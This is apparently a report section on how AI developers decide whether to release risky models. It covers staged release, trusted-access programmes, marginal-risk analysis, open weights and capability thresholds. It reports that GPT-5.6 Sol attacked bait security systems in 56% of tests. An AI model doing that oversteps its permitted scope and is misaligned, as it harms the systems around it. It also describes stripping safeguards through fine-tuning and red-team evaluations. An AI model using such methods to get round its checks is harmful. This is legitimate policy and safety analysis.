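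Outsiders had meanwhile begun to copy GPT-2. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not work for long once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version. OpenAI had not known before the announcement how close other laboratories were to building a similar model, and afterwards it could seldom find out how much progress others had made in copying it. They recommended better communication between laboratories, because the effect of one laboratory's restraint often depends on what the others publish.

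OpenAI released the full model in November, citing minimal evidence of misuse and useful applications such as code completion and grammar correction. The nine months had shown that a developer can use a delay to produce evidence, since nobody had those measurements in February, but they could not show whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay worked, or that the misuse was hidden, and there was no second GPT-2 released without a delay for comparison. OpenAI also had not said in advance what result would stop the release. Readers had believed the fake news about as often as the real articles, which a more cautious company might have taken as a reason to keep waiting.

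### Claude Mythos Preview

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described Mythos Preview as the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, began testing Mythos Preview in February 2026, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Anthropic announced the model on April 7.

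In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found nearly all of its thousands of zero-days without human steering. Anthropic described three that the maintainers had already repaired:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
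- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, let an attacker with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. An attacker cannot work out the flaw from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same description in April. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is serious.

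Anthropic withheld public access because it lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to develop these safeguards on a less capable model first. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it wanted to give defenders what it called a "head start". The case for delay is stronger here than it was for GPT-2, because maintainers can fix software flaws during the delay, while OpenAI had no comparable way to fix readers' willingness to believe plausible stories.

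Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

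In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that each had to meet the company's security requirements, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic now expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Palo Alto Networks had at first estimated that attackers would catch up in six months, but The Decoder reported that it later shortened this estimate considerably.

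OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, so everyone got a weak version first, whereas Anthropic gave a few organisations the full Mythos Preview model from the beginning. Anthropic's method puts the dangerous ability into real use sooner, which helps defenders. It is also easier to reverse, because Anthropic or its cloud partners can cut off a customer's access.

### How trusted access works

Trusted access needs a way to choose users, a limit on what each may do, and a way to detect abuse. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, but on October 6 it opened an expanded application scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

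| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

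The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team must supply proof of the company's security programme and of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

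In the latest generation, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which requires approval, and the publicly available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, and attributes the difference in their scores to Fable's safeguards. Anthropic has therefore moved from withholding a whole model to withholding some of its abilities. This preserves more of the model's benefits, but the public version is only as safe as its safeguards.

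Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers are exempt, which makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate misuse by them or by someone who has stolen their account. Applicants must also attest that they follow rules such as replacing access keys every seven days and, for the higher tiers, that they run background checks. The programme description does not mention routine inspections. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients, and the clients may not prompt it themselves.

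OpenAI has built a similar programme. It offered GPT-5.5 in a default version, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised authorised work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The default version may refuse and offer to write a scanner that finds vulnerable installations, or OpenAI may flag the chat and direct the user to the access programme. Refusing everyone would hinder defenders, who might need the exploit to confirm that a repair works.

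The programme is now called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, Daybreak Blue covers code review, malware analysis and similar defensive work, while Daybreak Red lets trusted partners test exploits and break into systems with permission. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI justified the expansion much as Anthropic had justified Glasswing, saying that defenders had little time to prepare before attackers used such tools at scale.

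OpenAI applied trusted access to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model introduced in April 2026 that helps researchers review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). To get access, organisations must do legitimate research aimed at improving human health and keep strong security controls. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for academic laboratories, open only to those at US universities. Vetted organisations that need less specialised help can apply for biology access to OpenAI's ordinary models, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

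The head-start argument is weaker in biology. A software company that finds a flaw can often send a repair to millions of machines, but a laboratory that uses GPT-Rosalind to design a cancer drug does nothing to protect people from a dangerous pathogen. Work on vaccines and diagnostics might protect them, but it takes much longer. The main reason to restrict GPT-Rosalind is therefore to keep out people who would misuse it, and OpenAI has no obvious date after which wider access would be safe.

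### The charge of marketing

Many critics saw the withholding of Mythos Preview as publicity. The Decoder called the phrase "too dangerous" a PR tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but said he had not been able to try it. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many professors in his field thought the model was roughly what they had expected.

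In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic for not comparing the model with existing automated security tools or giving any false-positive rates. If 900 of the 1,000 flaws a tool reports are false, maintainers have to read 900 useless reports to find the 100 real flaws. Khlaaf also objected that keeping the model private made it harder for independent experts to check Anthropic's claims, while letting the company present the secrecy as a public service. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, security blogger Davi Ottenheimer wrote that he found no count of zero-days in the long technical document published with the model.

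Anthropic later supplied part of what was missing in an update that, by Ottenheimer's account, listed 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model itself had rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that nearly 1,600 (90.6%) were genuine. That is far too many to dismiss as invention, but the unchecked reports could be less accurate, and the figures do not show what older tools would have found in the same code. According to the website AI Productivity, the model flagged five flaws in curl, a well-examined program, and only one was real. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought Mythos was at most slightly better than earlier tools, but Whatschat also quotes him cautioning that he had tested it on just one program.

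False positives matter more for judging the model's usefulness than its danger. A maintainer has to examine every report, whereas an attacker can try the suggested flaws until one works. The figures Khlaaf wanted would have helped the public judge how impressive Mythos was, but even a high false-positive rate would not have shown that it was safe to release. Her complaint about access is harder to answer, because outside researchers could have measured both the errors and the danger if Anthropic had given more of them access.

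Defenders of Anthropic can cite the companies that joined Glasswing. Google took part even though it develops competing models and had little reason to help Anthropic advertise. According to WaveSpeed, Cisco said the work had shown it could find and fix flaws at a speed and scale previously impossible, and Microsoft said the model was helping to strengthen important code. Their participation suggests that the model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that public release would have been disastrous, because they received free use of a powerful tool and several sell security products. Swire and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, both said organisations have little to lose by predicting calamity.

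Independent testing is better evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though the model faced almost no defences in these tests. Martin compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still considered the model "a big deal". Swire advised every defender to take it seriously. Ajder, another commentator quoted alongside Khlaaf, thought the claims were substantial and rejected the charge of "security theatre".

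Anthropic's timing gave the critics another argument. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release, yet a week later it launched Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". The two statements are easier to reconcile if the new safeguards were strong but imprecise, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that they might also divert legitimate security work to a weaker model. Anthropic gained attention by withholding the earlier model, but it also gave up two months of sales to the public. The evidence indicates that the withheld model's ability is real and serious, but Anthropic described it more dramatically than it had documented it.

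### Who decides who is trusted

A developer that restricts a model to protect the public also decides who benefits from it. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, which could repair their products months before smaller rivals could use the same tool. The public also benefited, since a repair to Windows or the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation that runs its own unusual software gained little from repairs to other people's code, and that software would be just as exposed once attackers had a similar model.

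Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* described the April releases of Mythos Preview, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.4-Cyber as a new and concerning trend. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contributed to the *TIME* article of that title. According to CSET's 2026 summary, which has the same title, the article raises the question of who should govern access to such systems. At present, developers mostly govern it themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, while newcomers must pass a detailed review and show what work they cannot do in the tier below.

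Access has widened since April. Independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software can now apply for Defense Access, and in August Anthropic created a $35 million fund to provide free use to open-source developers and critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. Vetting and admitting that many applicants would weaken the charge of favouritism but give thieves and dishonest insiders more accounts to exploit. High demand had already pushed reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target.

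*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. This would also help with the problem Khlaaf raised, because researchers who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A board could admit critics the company would rather keep out, but only if the developer agreed to hand over the choice or a law required it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, but it has not committed to letting such a body decide who may use its models.

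## The case for open release unless added risk is shown

Open release avoids the question of who should choose the trusted users, because anyone can download the weights. Its defenders think models should normally be published this way, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first show that releasing it would add serious risk beyond what people already face. Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, this rule favours releasing it, whereas the reasoning behind staged release favours waiting.

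### What defenders of openness want to protect

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of open weights and a method for judging their risks. Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many uses. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and non-profit groups, but a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

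The first benefit of releasing a model's weights is that anyone can look for faults in the model and check its developer's claims without asking permission. Khlaaf complained that outsiders could not do this with Mythos Preview. Researchers also need the weights for some work on how models function internally. With the weights, they can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. A closed model's safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulating online behavior that includes insults. But weights do not reveal the training data, so researchers often cannot trace a bias to its source.

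Open weights also make it cheaper to compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing. A company that downloads the models does not have to pay this. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own records without sending them to anyone, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can train a model to use it better. But open weights are unlikely to reduce the market power of the few companies that make the chips.

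The political argument for open release is that people with the weights can set their own limits on what a model may do. The developer of a closed model sets those limits for every user, much as social media companies do for their platforms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that open weights let people outside a few powerful countries and laboratories develop, test and govern AI. The framework was written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.

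These benefits are plausible, but few people have measured them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found little research on the economic effects of advanced open models and had to infer them from studies of open science and open-source software. Defenders of openness therefore ask for better evidence of harm than anyone yet has of the benefits.

### The marginal-risk method

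Kapoor and colleagues estimate the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search, in six steps adapted from the way computer-security staff analyse threats. Suppose a model can explain a standard way of copying DNA that is already in molecular biology textbooks. An analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it might be someone with little laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen and needs this method for one step.
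2. Establish the existing risk without open models. The same person can already learn the method from a textbook, a website or a university course.
3. Describe the existing defences. Laboratories control access to dangerous samples, and some companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Neither defence depends on keeping the method secret.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Researchers could give one group textbooks and the internet, give a second group the model as well, and compare how well they do a harmless task that uses the same method. If the groups do equally well, the model's explanation adds almost nothing.
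5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. If the model did help, DNA suppliers could check orders more thoroughly, whichever model the customer had used.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that the model only explains the method.

The marginal risk of a model explaining what a textbook already explains is probably very low. That result applies to one threat and one ability, so it does not clear the whole model for release. If the model could also work out why an experiment had failed, it would provide help that otherwise comes from an experienced colleague, and the analyst would have to assess the marginal risk again.

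Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said those six studies had not, on their own, shown that open models added risk, but that this did not make the studies wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. After Mythos Preview, both assumptions need to be checked again before anyone relies on that 2024 result.

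Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, which made such images much easier to produce than with Photoshop, and victims had already suffered. Yet Kapoor and colleagues did not think anyone could stop the spread of the general models, some of which run on a phone. They recommended acting against versions built for this purpose and the images themselves. High marginal risk is therefore not always a reason to restrict weights, especially when people already have them.

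Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It cannot weigh the marginal risk against the benefits or cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### The NTIA report

The US government adopted similar reasoning in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report requested in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report used a marginal-risk analysis and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

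The advocacy group Public Knowledge described the finding as one of insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. That is a weaker claim than saying open weights are safe, and it supports release only if the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could perfectly predict how well models will perform.

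According to the Benton Institute's summary, NTIA recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match closed ones, develop benchmarks for when to consider action, and keep enough experts on staff to interpret the results. Officials could then restrict access if the evidence justified it. Open release was therefore a provisional policy, although the benchmarks for reconsidering it did not yet exist.

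President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but federal policy continued to favour openness. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide how to release their models.

### A baseline that moves

To measure added risk, a developer has to decide what to compare its model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. One company could therefore judge a release dangerous that another would judge harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers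 do not consistently specify which they use.

A baseline set by the best model already available rises with every release. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack and that one succeeds without AI. Suppose also that developers may release a model if it adds less than one success a year to this baseline. Ten models follow, each adding 0.8. All ten pass, but together they raise the number of successes from one to nine a year. If developers had compared each model with the world before AI, the second model would have failed because it brings the total increase to 1.6.

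Percentages make the rise even harder to notice. In this example, the first model increases the number of successful attacks by 80% and the tenth by about 10%, though each adds 0.8 attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

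Comparison with competitors can also excuse recklessness. Suppose three companies each plan a release with an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 87.5%. If one company withdraws, the chance is still 75%, so each can say that its own release adds only 12.5 percentage points. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking in this way. Some companies' safety frameworks do take account of what competitors have released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, warns that one company's lower standards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time.

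One remedy is to measure added risk against a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then calculates how much the models add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as web search. It rejects using all available models as the baseline, because some widely available ones already lack sufficient safeguards.

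Defenders of openness can reply that using a fixed baseline means blaming the latest developer for what earlier ones did. If the ninth model in the example is already on thousands of computers, withholding the tenth prevents only 0.8 successful attacks a year. This is a good argument about the effect of a single decision, but the tenth model's added benefit is smaller too. Most people who would use it could use the ninth instead, so a developer cannot fairly weigh its full benefits against only its marginal risk.

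A developer can use a moving baseline to measure what its own release would change. A government needs a fixed baseline to measure how much the danger has grown overall, because a moving one would miss a gradual rise. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. That baseline also moves, but small increases in risk cannot accumulate because the rule allows none.

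### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall published weights if it has underestimated the danger. It also cannot see how people use them, so it may never learn of the mistake.

Tse and colleagues point out that not all attackers need to be skilled. One professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

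Safeguards trained into the weights are easy to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, a few harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have restored that knowledge by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, although a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

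Kapoor and colleagues reply that closed models are not automatically safe either. Users have found ways around their safeguards, and some companies let customers train hosted models further, which can also make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company watching people use a model to find software flaws may be unable to tell attackers from defenders. Open models can still be controlled to some extent, because the sites that host them can remove harmful versions. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run and adapt open models on their own machines, so they depend less on a few suppliers.

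These replies show that open and closed models differ less than they first appear to. Still, a company that discovers a way around its filters can fix them for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights has to rely on users to install a safer version, which an attacker has no reason to do. Open weights therefore need a larger margin of safety, and Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold at a lower level of ability for them than for closed models.

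### Testing the worst case before release

Testing only the version of an open model that the developer plans to publish is not enough, because others can alter it. OpenAI tried a stricter test before it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose.

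The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one of this quality from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking exercises with a terminal. They did not release the altered models.

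OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could alter gpt-oss to reach "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below that level. They also asked whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than open models already available for download, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

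In biology, the training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on everything else. It did not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

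The hacking training made little difference because most of the altered model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI released it.

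The study was much better evidence than the published model's refusal rate, though OpenAI was assessing its own product. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and a later attacker could have better ones.

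The study still has the problem of a moving baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one of OpenAI's biology tests, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. If several open models are already close to expert level, the next one can add very little and still be worrying. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of small advances in open releases could reach a High or Critical level without any obvious jump. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

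### Degrees of openness

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe, rather than choosing between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Developers would still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as with some collections of medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. If no level of access was safe, developers would not release the model.

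The proposal reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to provide credible evidence that it can manage the risks. It leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and other experts. Its middle level is also fragile. Meta restricted downloads of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights soon spread to the public. A sandbox is safer in this respect because users never hold a copy.

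Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from altered versions.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Full open weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protective measures | In stages, to vetted users, or hosted while the developer decides about the weights |
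| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended until the developer has assessed the model again |

The boundaries between zones depend partly on how well a society can withstand misuse, so a model could move from one zone to another as defences improve. The proposal also keeps part of the marginal-risk approach. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, and those well behind would get a lighter check. Developers would periodically review the combined effect of past releases to guard against a gradual rise in risk.

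Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and then the company offered wider access through its own servers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

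## The case for a line drawn at dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluations cannot settle whether to release a model unless the developer has decided beforehand what results would count against release. OpenAI had not done this for GPT-2. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have tried to do it through safety frameworks, published policies for handling the most dangerous abilities a model might have. The company names an ability, tests new models for it, and commits to adding safeguards or stopping work if a model reaches a set level of that ability, called a capability threshold.

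At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers committed to publishing thresholds for severe risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Of the 12 published policies METR examined, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

### How a capability threshold works

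OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. High, the level OpenAI used in its gpt-oss tests, concerns existing routes to severe harm. A model reaches Critical if it could open a new kind of route.

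Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with cutoffs it set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around the released model's refusals, and it gives that version the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people often discover how to get more out of a model later. If the scores are high or hard to interpret, the company can ask experts to investigate. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

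A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it, because the model could do damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

### Why developers measure ability and not harm

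A developer can test a model's abilities in its own laboratory, but the harm the model will do depends on how many people try to misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes, none of which the developer can observe before release. Anterola and colleagues would rather base thresholds on expected harm, but the estimate they use for the world's annual losses from cybercrime, about $500 billion, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

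Developers can also act on dangerous capabilities early. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding that it has. In late 2025, it began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity.

The disadvantage is that a model's ability does not always match the harm it could cause. A model that can break into a bank is over the threshold whether ten people or ten million can use it. OpenAI does consider harm when it chooses what to track. One of its criteria is that the harm must be something people could not achieve with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. It also uses 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology, so a long series of slightly more helpful models cannot raise the baseline.

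### What the companies' thresholds cover

The three best-known frameworks differ most on cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues compare the frameworks' wording, which the table paraphrases. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to attack a system.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Ability |
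| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | With tools but no human help, the model builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or it plans and carries out a new form of attack from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
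| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | |

OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger. But a model that can automate attacks could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold if hardly any attackers would use it, because it would not be expected to cause the harm. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described cyber abilities that "could pose serious risks" but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues found in July that Anthropic still tested its models for these abilities but had not committed to act on any result.

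Six weeks after that version took effect, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. A company can evidently hold back a model without a written threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision from the policy, which would not have required the company to do the same with its next model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish known biological and chemical weapons from new ones. OpenAI's High threshold, used in the gpt-oss tests, covers models that help novices with known threats. Its Critical threshold covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process themselves when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's corresponding levels are CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

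OpenAI's April 2025 definitions appear to still be in force in December 2026, although the company announced in August that it would revise them. In May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### Astra and Terra

OpenAI first put its Critical threshold to real use on August 7, 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

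OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

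OpenAI continued some work on Astra while it investigated. It paused some training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security standard. The company restarted its largest suspended training run on August 28, four days before the designation.

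In the post where it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI also concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it began releasing the model two days later. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who made 20 such requests would still have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt were independent. OpenAI therefore adds filters and monitoring, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and planned to give access to vetted defenders in its Daybreak programme later.

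OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack anything on its own initiative. The researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned these precautions might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

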